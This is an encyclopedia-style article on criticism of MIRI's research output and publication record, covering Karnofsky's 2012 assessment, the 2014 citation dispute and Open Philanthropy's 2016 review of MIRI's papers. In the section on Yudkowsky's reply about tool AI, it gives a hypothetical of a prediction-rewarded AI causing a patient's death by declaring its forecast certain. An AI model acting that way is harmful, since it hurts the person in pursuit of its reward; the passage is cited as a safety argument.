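# Criticism of MIRI's research output and publication record

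## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 case against funding the Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was renamed in 2013. Critics have complained for more than a decade that it produces too little research and submits too little of it to outside experts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and detailed version of this complaint in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), where he explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors.

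Part of the dispute concerns how papers are published. In peer review, independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public, often on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. A technical report is a paper that an organisation publishes itself, without outside review. A technical report can be excellent and reviewers can accept a weak paper, but a donor who cannot judge the mathematics at least knows that someone with no stake in the organisation read a peer-reviewed paper and could have rejected it.

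### The institute and its evaluator

The institute's stated goal was Friendly AI, its name for a highly capable AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. Its staff hoped to work out the theory of such a system, and perhaps to build one, before anyone built a dangerous one. The public mostly saw the institute's other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading researcher, wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking, and a Harry Potter story with the same purpose. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference held every year from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) puts attendance at about 1,000.

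In an interview with Karnofsky (2011), Jasen Murray and other staff described the institute's finances and how they divided their time. The institute spent around $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was writing two popular books on rationality. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. Murray ran a programme that brought in visiting fellows for a few months at a time. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to place the institute's ideas in academic publications, and Peter de Blanc was trying to get a paper or two into a conference on general AI. The staff described publishing mainly as a way to gain prestige and engage with other intellectuals.

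Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective and scalable programmes, and for years the institute fell outside its scope. That changed in September 2011 with GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving. It later grew into Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky had already written in a 2010 GiveWell blog post that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute did not look like a strong opportunity for a donor.

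### The case about the organisation

Karnofsky published his 2012 assessment only on Less Wrong, a discussion site where he expected the institute's supporters to see it. Roughly half of it concerned the organisation rather than its theory. GiveWell could usually ask whether a charity's activity had worked elsewhere. But the institute was attempting something without precedent, so Karnofsky thought he had to judge whether its people were capable of it.

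Karnofsky began with the institute's own writing. It had published an enormous amount of argument, and he had read a very large share of it without finding a clear answer to three objections he considered basic. Because one of the institute's main aims was to persuade people of the risks of AI, he took this as a sign of poor general competence.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had too few endorsements. If its claims were as important as its staff believed, and the staff argued them well, he expected more impressive people to endorse them publicly. Supporters pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after watching both speak at the Summit he suspected that they disagreed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a better example. According to the staff in the 2011 interview, Tallinn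 had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and found none. Karnofsky debated Tallinn later that year and still held his objections afterward.

Karnofsky's most lasting complaint concerned feedback loops, by which he meant regular outside tests of whether an organisation's work is succeeding. Nonprofits usually lack the feedback that companies get from customers, and Karnofsky considered this one of the main reasons they fail to have an effect. He therefore liked to see nonprofits create their own tests, and suggested that the institute either win endorsements from people who were hard to convince or develop a harmless innovation that outsiders would recognise as an achievement, preferably one that could sell. He welcomed the institute's recent strategic plan and new monthly updates, but found no clear measure by which it was committing to judge itself,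 only basic targets such as a new website and vague ones such as "publish more papers".

Karnofsky thought the lack of tests was especially harmful because the staff and their supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed reading most of the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but they did not persuade him that this belief was true, since a person can write sensible essays about basketball without being able to play. He worried that staff who overrated their own reasoning would blame disagreement on other people's inferior reasoning, and would hire and listen to those who already agreed with them.

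Karnofsky commented on research output near the end of this list. The institute existed to develop Friendly AI or the theory behind it, but it seemed to spend most of its time on Less Wrong posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books. He wrote that its output of publications per person "seems low", but this was an impression, given without a count or a comparison with another research group. He also objected that a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the budget was $541,080, pointed to a major failure of hiring or internal controls. However, he believed the staff sincerely wanted to help the world, and he thought well of the new leadership under Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011.

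More papers alone would probably not have satisfied him. In the 2011 interview, he had listed publications, patents and commercially viable inventions as the kinds of "impressive" results the institute lacked, and had added that its existing publications were in philosophy, which he considered of doubtful relevance. He said that the mission required none of these things, but he reasoned that people with rare insight into general intelligence ought to be able to do something difficult that others could recognise. If they never did, a donor had little reason to believe in the insight. The staff had doubts about patents and commercial products, because spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could work against their mission of getting a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky replied that they could choose harmless fields such as speech recognition and machine translation,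 where he doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. The staff broadly disagreed, but said that they were still discussing the question and might change their minds. They also admitted that they had often changed course. For example, Yudkowsky had begun a programming language called Flare and then decided that it was the wrong problem.

### The theory, and the argument from a tiny chance

The other half of the 2012 post set out three objections to the institute's theory. First, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked an AI's "Friendly" design, because complex, untested plans usually fail. Second, he argued that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who decides what to do, while an agent would make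 the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky believed that most software works as a tool or easily could, that a very capable AI could too, and that such an AI would be far safer and could even help with Friendly AI research. Third, he thought it over 90% likely that the future would differ so much from the institute's scenario that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant. The second objection is the most relevant to the publication record, because he complained that practically nothing public explained why advanced AI should be an agent. The closest he found was an old essay by Yudkowsky, which he judged vague. The leading AI models of 2026 work as agents, which counts against his guess that tools would be the default.

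Many supporters told him that none of this mattered much, because with the survival of humanity at stake even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence promises a reward so vast that naive arithmetic favours handing over one's wallet. The same argument would support any organisation with a large enough goal, however badly run. In 2011 he had told the staff that a project must first meet basic standards of credibility and have a workable approach. They agreed, and said that they did not make the supporters' argument themselves, though others might make it on their behalf. He also disagreed that donors should support the institute because it was the only group working on the problem. They could put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends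 grants later, and wait for a better candidate.

Karnofsky listed what might change his mind. He promised to read and carefully consider a reply of up to 50,000 words if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board authorised it and approved it for public release. He would also take into account better achievements or endorsements, and clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting the institute's actual arguments would change his view somewhat.

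### The replies

Muehlhauser read a draft before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this candour strongly in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser also listed reforms. The institute had hired a director of development, set up a working donor database and consolidated its bank accounts so that several people checked them. It also had its first strategic plan, eleven years after its founding. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser said he had spent over a hundred hours on the plan while still an intern. When he took over and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for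 their advice. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, which was a real change of direction but also shows how few the institute had produced until then.

Muehlhauser (2012) gave his full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He accepted that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, which he said it had not tried very hard to get. But he pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the work of researchers associated with the institute. He thought commercial products would have distracted staff from the mission. He agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but thought this was hard for a group concerned with events thirty years away.

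Muehlhauser's own comparison with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute weakens that last defence. The Oxford group worked on the same long-range questions, and he acknowledged that it had many peer-reviewed papers and that its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had won major awards. So the subject did not prevent outside recognition, although a university post surely made it easier to get. Muehlhauser argued that the two groups complemented each other because Oxford supplied credibility, while an independent institute could pursue research that academics found strange and recruit in unusual ways. He believed the Sequences and the Harry Potter story had raised more awareness of AI risk than a set of careful academic papers normally would have.

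He had a stronger answer on how staff spent their time. He said a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and until very recently the institute had neither, so it built a movement first. This fits what staff told Karnofsky in 2011, that they were still laying the groundwork for a project that might cost several million dollars a year. It explains the lack of a large research programme better than it explains why the researchers already on the payroll published so little. Karnofsky replied that this defence meant the institute had to meet a higher standard. A group with one narrow research task can promise particular results and be held to them, whereas a group that does whatever might reduce the risk gives donors less to check, and so has to show that it is exceptional as a whole. Karnofsky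 had enjoyed the essays, the story and the Summit, but did not think they showed this.

Yudkowsky himself replied to the argument about tool AI. In Muehlhauser's summary of the reply, a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike internally than they appeared from outside. Both would need a model of the world, a way to represent what the user wants, and specialists who could see from the mathematics how the design might go wrong. An instruction to only give advice is simple in English but hard to specify in code. For instance, a system rewarded for accurate predictions might cause a patient's death by telling them it was certain. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams chose not to build one, a seventh might.

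Yudkowsky also denied that the institute's earlier silence on tool AI showed negligence. He argued that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of tool AI as the obvious solution either, and that nearly every critic expected the institute to have discussed a different obvious solution. That is a fair answer to the charge of negligence. But his detailed treatment of the question appeared only after Karnofsky had asked for one, which supports the narrower complaint about what the institute had put in writing.

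### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, which made a grant to MIRI that year. He described his change of view in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2012, he recalled, he had assumed that any important subject has a community of experts, and that if the relevant experts ignored MIRI, they must have strong arguments against it. His best guess was that their argument was the tool–agent distinction. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked on machine learning, and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

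Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then made a case that Karnofsky found very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. It received a good deal of favourable attention, though he had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. He found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher rely on anything like his tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in early 2015 finally convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and certain MIRI staff. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

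Karnofsky later softened his demand for feedback loops but did not abandon it. In the shorter summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he used to be pessimistic about any project without them and now saw reasonable hope for some that relied on careful reasoning. He changed his mind largely because of history. The longer document names Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the American defence research agency DARPA as institutions that produced great value despite facing little competition or accountability. These are better examples of patience than of doing without visible results, since all three produced inventions that outsiders could recognise. Karnofsky still thought that projects without feedback loops called for extra caution, and that effective altruists, the community of donors and researchers around GiveWell and MIRI, gave the point too little weight.

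Most of this concerns the cause rather than MIRI itself. Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and addressed some of his criticisms, particularly about its lack of focus, but he counted this among the lesser reasons for his change of view. He did not withdraw his 2012 remark about publications per person, and he did not name any MIRI paper as having persuaded him.

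## Counting MIRI's papers and citations: the 2014 dispute

Within a year of Karnofsky's assessment, the Singularity Institute had changed its name and given up much of the work he questioned. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Singularity Summit in December 2012, and a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in rational thinking. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute took its present name in January 2013. In April, Muehlhauser announced that it would put less effort into outreach and turn its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

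Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records the reasons Muehlhauser gave at a meeting with Karnofsky later that year. He thought nobody else would do the technical work. He also expected it to attract stronger thinkers than strategy research did, and to get more traction with universities. Yudkowsky cared less about outside influence. He had little hope of handing results to another group about to build a dangerous AI, and wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves. Citations are therefore a fair test of Muehlhauser's hopes but a poorer test of Yudkowsky's.

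The new work centred on workshops in mathematical logic, the first in November 2012. It led to a draft paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. They replaced truth with probability, and argued that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it tolerates an arbitrarily small error. On his blog, the mathematician John Baez called the result potentially interesting.

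### The critic's case

The argument about MIRI's output took place on Tumblr. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, preserves it with commentary by the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years before. The critic, who used the name su3su2u1, had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning.

su3su2u1 began with an insult, that MIRI mainly produced fan fiction and blog posts. Alexander answered that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other prominent people had paid attention to its cause, that Bostrom's best-selling *Superintelligence* drew partly on its ideas, and that it had many papers on its website. su3su2u1 went through those papers and counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's whole existence. Most physics students, the critic wrote, publish that many on their own by the end of a doctorate,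 in about half the time.

The current publication list on MIRI's website roughly supports this. It has nine journal articles dated 2014 or earlier. Two are short pieces for a broad readership, in *Think* and *Communications of the ACM*, and a third, in *Physica Scripta*, came out in December 2014, after the exchange. Excluding these three leaves six. The list also has 16 conference and workshop papers, a few more than su3su2u1 found. A physicist may undervalue these, because computer scientists publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. But MIRI presented nearly all of its papers at small meetings on general AI or on computing and philosophy, not at the leading AI conferences.

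su3su2u1 cared more about citations than about the number of papers. The purpose of MIRI's outreach, on this argument, was to get AI researchers working on its ideas, and citations show directly whether they are. An endorsement from a famous cosmologist is only a means to that end, so there is no reason to measure endorsements when anyone can look up citations. Endorsements can also mislead. BlackLight Power, a company that su3su2u1 described as run by a crackpot who thought he could get energy by burning water, had raised nearly $100 million and had well-known names in the energy business behind it. Almost nobody cited MIRI, su3su2u1 wrote, except MIRI itself and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The critic also quoted Karnofsky's remark about low output per person.

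su3su2u1 gave no citation totals. The one comparison was with the critic's own most cited physics paper, which supposedly had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed papers together, and nobody can check that against a pseudonym. Still, Alexander accepted that MIRI had done poorly at getting results published and cited. He pointed out that Stuart Russell, a co-author of the AI textbook that Muehlhauser had mentioned in his reply to Karnofsky, planned to attend a MIRI workshop. su3su2u1 replied that Russell could help most by publishing a good technical result with Yudkowsky. I think a fair reading is that the citation argument was strong for the older work and premature for the mathematics, most of which was less than two years old.

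su3su2u1 liked MIRI's papers on Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of proof cannot show in general that whatever it proves is true, so an AI that acts only on proofs would struggle to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. But the critic was also a little unfair in complaining that none of these results had been peer reviewed. MIRI researchers had already taken one, on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate, to a 2014 workshop at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

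### The defences

Alexander and two others argued that MIRI had published little mathematics because it had only just started doing any. The publication list does show an increase in research, with 8 entries for 2012 and 22 for 2013. However, 16 of those 22 are technical reports, working papers, notes or drafts, and none of the other six belongs to the new work in logic, so that work had not yet passed outside review.

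su3su2u1 did not accept that the institute had been an outreach group before 2013, having heard its speakers describe Friendly AI research as their main purpose. The record mostly supports the critic. Alexander could quote a 2008 website that named research, education and outreach together, but the mission in the institute's tax filings from 2010 to 2012 began with developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. MIRI's own history puts its focus on foundational mathematics in the years 2013 to 2018, yet in a later fundraising appeal MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. The change of direction explains why there were few papers in logic. It does not explain why a research institute had published so little of anything else.

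Alexander next argued that no journal existed for research on when advanced AI might arrive or how dangerous it would be, and that the few people working on such questions cited each other because there were so few of them. He compared them with the three or four teams who studied the same psychiatric questionnaire as he did. This is a reasonable explanation for the citations but a weaker one for the publication record. Between 2012 and 2014 MIRI's authors placed articles on these subjects in journals of philosophy and AI, so journals would accept the work, at least when someone wrote it up for them. Four of the nine journal articles had co-authors from the Oxford institute. Alexander conceded that his explanation did not cover mathematics, which has plenty of journals.

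Rob Bensinger, the only MIRI employee in the conversation, blamed a shortage of staff. MIRI's two new researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, still needed training. Yudkowsky was very slow at formal writing, and Bensinger believed that a mathematics professor was tutoring him in it. MIRI wanted to hire a science writer to turn results into papers, so that researchers would not have to split their time between research and writing. It had a budget of about $1 million a year and was competing for staff with companies such as Google, which Alexander estimated paid twice as much.

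Bensinger's account was probably accurate. It implied that more papers would appear once the new researchers had settled in, and they did in 2015. The older drafts fared worse. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that Christiano was writing a journal version of the result on truth and probability, and Bensinger said a year later that Christiano was still working on it. MIRI still lists the paper as a draft.

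Other defenders were more combative and denied that MIRI should try to publish more. Alexander summarised their view with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They argued that universities reward papers and citations, so academics spend time formatting, resubmitting and pleasing editors when they could be making progress. MIRI had donors who did not demand this, and these defenders thought it would be foolish to give up that freedom for prestige. Alexander had some sympathy with them, because he was then doing a study that would have taken two hours without the paperwork and was taking weeks with it.

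His example does not carry over well to mathematics. A reader of the blog pointed out that a mathematician has no patients or ethics board, and that most of the labour is in writing the proof clearly, after which sending it to a journal is a small extra step. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, agreed that counting papers was silly, because it encourages people to cut their work into the smallest pieces a journal will accept. But he thought that a proof nobody has written up in full is only a promising idea, since writing it up often reveals serious problems. Another mathematician said that a surprising number of proofs fail when people try to turn a sketch into a finished document, and added that MIRI had less excuse than most. MIRI argued that AI designers must prove their systems safe because a design that merely seems right could be disastrous, so it should have held its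 own proofs to the same standard.

This answers the Goodhart argument better than an appeal to prestige does, because a group can ignore its publication count and still write out its proofs in full for strangers to check. Not doing so was a real risk, since a reviewer for Open Philanthropy found errors in MIRI's proofs in 2016.

### RationalWiki's version

RationalWiki, a website whose volunteer editors criticise pseudoscience and fringe beliefs, repeated the charge more harshly. Its article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, as it stood in March 2021, claimed that MIRI had produced fewer papers in a decade and a half than a physics student does during a doctorate. That is false unless most of the papers are left out. MIRI's list has 84 entries up to the end of 2015, including ten journal articles and 22 conference or workshop papers. A productive student might match the number of journal articles, but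 would be very unlikely to produce 32 papers in total.

The same article called Yudkowsky almost entirely unpublished outside his own foundation and blogs. This too is overstated, since his record includes chapters in books from Springer, Oxford and Cambridge. The article also reported that journals in the JSTOR archive had cited his papers only twice by 2015, but JSTOR covers little computer science, so this is weak evidence about his influence on AI. The article was right that Yudkowsky wrote all of the institute's early publications. MIRI's list has only five entries from 2001 to 2008, all by him alone, and the record from these years supports the critics much more strongly than anything after 2012.

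RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, also as of March 2021, was more accurate. It said that the institute had no articles in peer-reviewed journals until 2012, when it had two in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* and one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. These counts match MIRI's list exactly. But the article omitted the eleven conference papers from 2009 to 2011 and covered no publications after 2012, although by 2021 MIRI researchers had also published in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* and *The Journal of Philosophy*.

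In *Ineffective altruism*, the cryptocurrency writer David Gerard (2023) mocked effective altruists for spending charitable money on Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford. His complaint was about the spending of the same circle of donors, not MIRI's papers.

### What a paper cost

Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, later counted 10 papers that MIRI had released on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, the period just after the Tumblr argument. The main agenda was Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should reason, decide and trust itself. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. At that rate, it would have spent about $2.06 million over the fifteen months, or roughly $200,000 per paper. That figure includes administration, workshops and everything else MIRI did, so the research alone cost less.

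Output per researcher is harder to judge because the number of researchers is uncertain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had looked at figures for academics such as Norwegian computer scientists put the usual rate at about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year. Ten papers in fifteen months is eight a year, so MIRI would have been within that range with 8 to 16 researchers, and above it with fewer. In the 2014 exchange, Bensinger named three people who were then doing the technical work, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, while Alexander counted fourteen employees and associates with "research" in their titles, some of whom studied history or strategy. These counts suggest lower and upper limits, and the table adds six as a middle guess.

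| What counts | Papers | Spending per paper | Per person-year, 3 researchers | Per person-year, 6 researchers | Per person-year, 14 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the technical agendas | 10 | $206,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Papers in conference proceedings | 4 | $516,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The second row counts only the four technical papers from 2015 that MIRI lists in published conference proceedings. Including the three that went to AAAI workshops, which usually review papers less strictly, would bring the total to seven. Some work from these months passed review later in 2016, too late to count here.

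If only peer-reviewed papers count, the cost per paper more than doubles, and a team of six falls from above the usual range to the bottom of it. The Forum commenter likewise thought MIRI was about on par in peer-reviewed technical work. That may be slightly generous, since most academics also teach and several of MIRI's papers had outside co-authors. Even so, the enormous shortfall that su3su2u1 described had mostly gone by 2015, at least in the number of papers, which doesn't measure their quality.

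## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers

By 2016 MIRI was publishing at a respectable rate, but donors without the mathematical background still could not judge the quality of its papers. Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant, asked specialists to review some of the papers and published many of their reports.

### Agent Foundations and the digits of pi

The papers belonged to Agent Foundations, an agenda that MIRI first published in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of changes to its papers, the agenda got that name only in July 2016, when MIRI needed to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. Soares (2016) explained the approach in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. MIRI's researchers imagined designing a safe AI with an enormously powerful computer, perhaps one the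 size of Jupiter, and looked for the steps that nobody would know how to take even then.

One of these steps is handling logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that take too much computation to check. For example, nobody can calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 5 at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. It in effect assumes unlimited time to think, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one already accepts. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability has to be 0 or 1.

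In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) asked what a reasoner with limited time should do instead. A program whose probabilities only have to become correct eventually could give nonsense answers about a digit until it finished calculating it. The researchers therefore required the program to respect logical relations between statements before it can prove them. As the program considers more distant digits, the sum of its probabilities for the ten possible values must approach 1.

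That rule does not make the ten probabilities equal. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses the other half of the problem, learning from observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of pi should consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. The paper models this with a forecaster who keeps making predictions and learns the answers after longer and longer delays, as would happen if each answer took longer to calculate.

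### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous eighteen months and chose five items. Besides the two papers above, it chose a paper on theorem proving by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy that took another approach to logical uncertainty, and an unpublished result called logical induction.

Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two advisers read each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Based on its account of who read what, there were seven outside reports, two on each paper except Fallenstein and Kumar's, for which it had trouble finding a qualified reader. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grants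 on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to the staff many times. Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, met for a day at the end to compare impressions.

No outsider reviewed logical induction, because at the time MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Christiano assessed it from a presentation. Academics reviewed Kosoy's draft, but Open Philanthropy published only reviews of the three finished papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reports from academics and four from advisers.

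### The verdicts

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception. It concerns software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Such software has difficulty proving the safety of a successor that reasons in the same way, a problem from MIRI's earlier papers on Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy of levels inside HOL, a logic used in proof-checking programs. A program at level *n*, which allows *n* rounds of replacement, can prove the safety of a successor at level *n* − 1. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

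The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but the authors had not yet tried the method on any real self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive they knew of from MIRI. They still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

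Reviewers were less favourable about *Inductive Coherence*. One academic saw no reason to think its particular requirements were the right ones. The same reviewer noted that its algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that a person who had to act soon could never know how close an early estimate was to the final one. An adviser added that a system could satisfy the definition and still be wrongly certain of something when someone used it. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a hopelessly slow method was progress because the existing theories of ideal learning could not be computed at all. This is a reasonable defence of the paper as theory, but it does not answer the adviser, whose concern was whether the theory applies to a system that stops computing and acts.

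*Asymptotic Convergence* did worst. One academic thought that any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write out a correct proof. The lower estimate is probably unfair, because that reviewer took the main result to be that the algorithm finishes in finite time. The main theorem says that the algorithm's predictions converge on those of the best possible forecaster. But Soares said the proof had taken less than a week.

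The advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce work comparable to the five items together in one to three years, and that a supervised student would do substantially more. They also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less confident in its doubts about the agenda's relevance than in its judgment that progress had been slow, and some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

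### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research, and instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, mostly for reasons other than its papers. It credited MIRI with explaining the value alignment problem, how to give an AI goals that match human values, as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. It thought MIRI brought new researchers into the field and contributed an unusually pessimistic view. It also thought MIRI's staff deserved some payment for the great deal of time they had spent on the review. And it did not fully trust its own verdict, because so few people were qualified to give one. Christiano, who had thought about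 these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have defended a grant of any size from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It expected to give similar amounts to good academic researchers, but said it did not consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs. The grant is therefore poor evidence that the papers were good. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI had little experience of machine learning and that its undiplomatic communication had discouraged some mainstream researchers from taking up the subject. It said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

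### The gaps in a proof

The most specific criticism concerned Lemma 7 of *Asymptotic Convergence*, on which the main theorem depends. The paper's algorithm has to choose among infinitely many forecasters, and it cannot simply count their past successes. Suppose one coin toss settles a thousand questions, and the answers all arrive together at the end. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads gets a thousand answers right through one lucky guess. The algorithm therefore compares forecasters on widely spaced questions, each asked after the previous one has been answered. Lemma 7 is, roughly, the claim that a rival can then never gain an unlimited lead over the best forecaster through luck.

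One academic found three gaps in the proof:

- The proof needs luck to average out to zero, given the record of what has happened so far. The authors defined that record using the total number of comparisons, which depends on later events. A fair coin gives no advantage to a gambler who knows only the past tosses, but it does to one who also knows that the game will continue, if only a head lets it continue.
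- The proof uses a limit on how likely a random total is to pass a fixed threshold. The authors put the number of comparisons so far into the threshold, and that number is itself random. The reviewer gave an extreme case: if the threshold is the total itself, the total always reaches it, whatever the limit says.
- The authors asserted without proof that their records formed a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state.

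The reviewer wrote that the results could not be considered established, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted a note confirming that each record depends only on earlier observations and that the records form a Markov chain. MIRI added these clarifications to the paper.

The revised paper handles the random threshold in the way the reviewer suggested. For each fixed number *t* of comparisons, the probability that a rival leads by at least *L* is no more than e^(−*b*(*L* + *ct*)), where *b* and *c* are positive. Adding this up over every possible *t* gives

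e^(−*bL*) / (1 − e^(−*bc*)),

which shrinks to zero as *L* grows, so an unlimited lead has probability zero.

*Asymptotic Convergence* still contains a smaller error. The number *c* equals a constant divided by *m*², where 1/*m* is the smallest disagreement between forecasters that the algorithm counts. The next line drops the *m*² as if this could only loosen the bound, but it tightens the bound when *m* is above 1. The lemma still holds, because the correct bound grows only about as fast as *m*² and the proof multiplies it by a factor that shrinks exponentially in *m*. But the mathematicians in the 2014 argument had warned about this kind of error when they said that writing a proof out in full tends to expose problems.

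The same reviewer also asked why the authors had not used the standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares correctly answered that the paper included its coin example to show this method failing. The objection suggests that even a careful expert had missed part of the paper's point.

### What Soares predicted

Before the papers went to the outside reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the verdicts. For each paper, Soares gave probabilities for a "bad", "meh" and "good" reception.

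| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |

Soares predicted the generally lukewarm reception. He also predicted that people would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring obvious simplifications, and an adviser did. But he expected most readers not to understand Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which got the best reviews, and he wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result of *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said that their content was mostly in line with Soares's forecasts.

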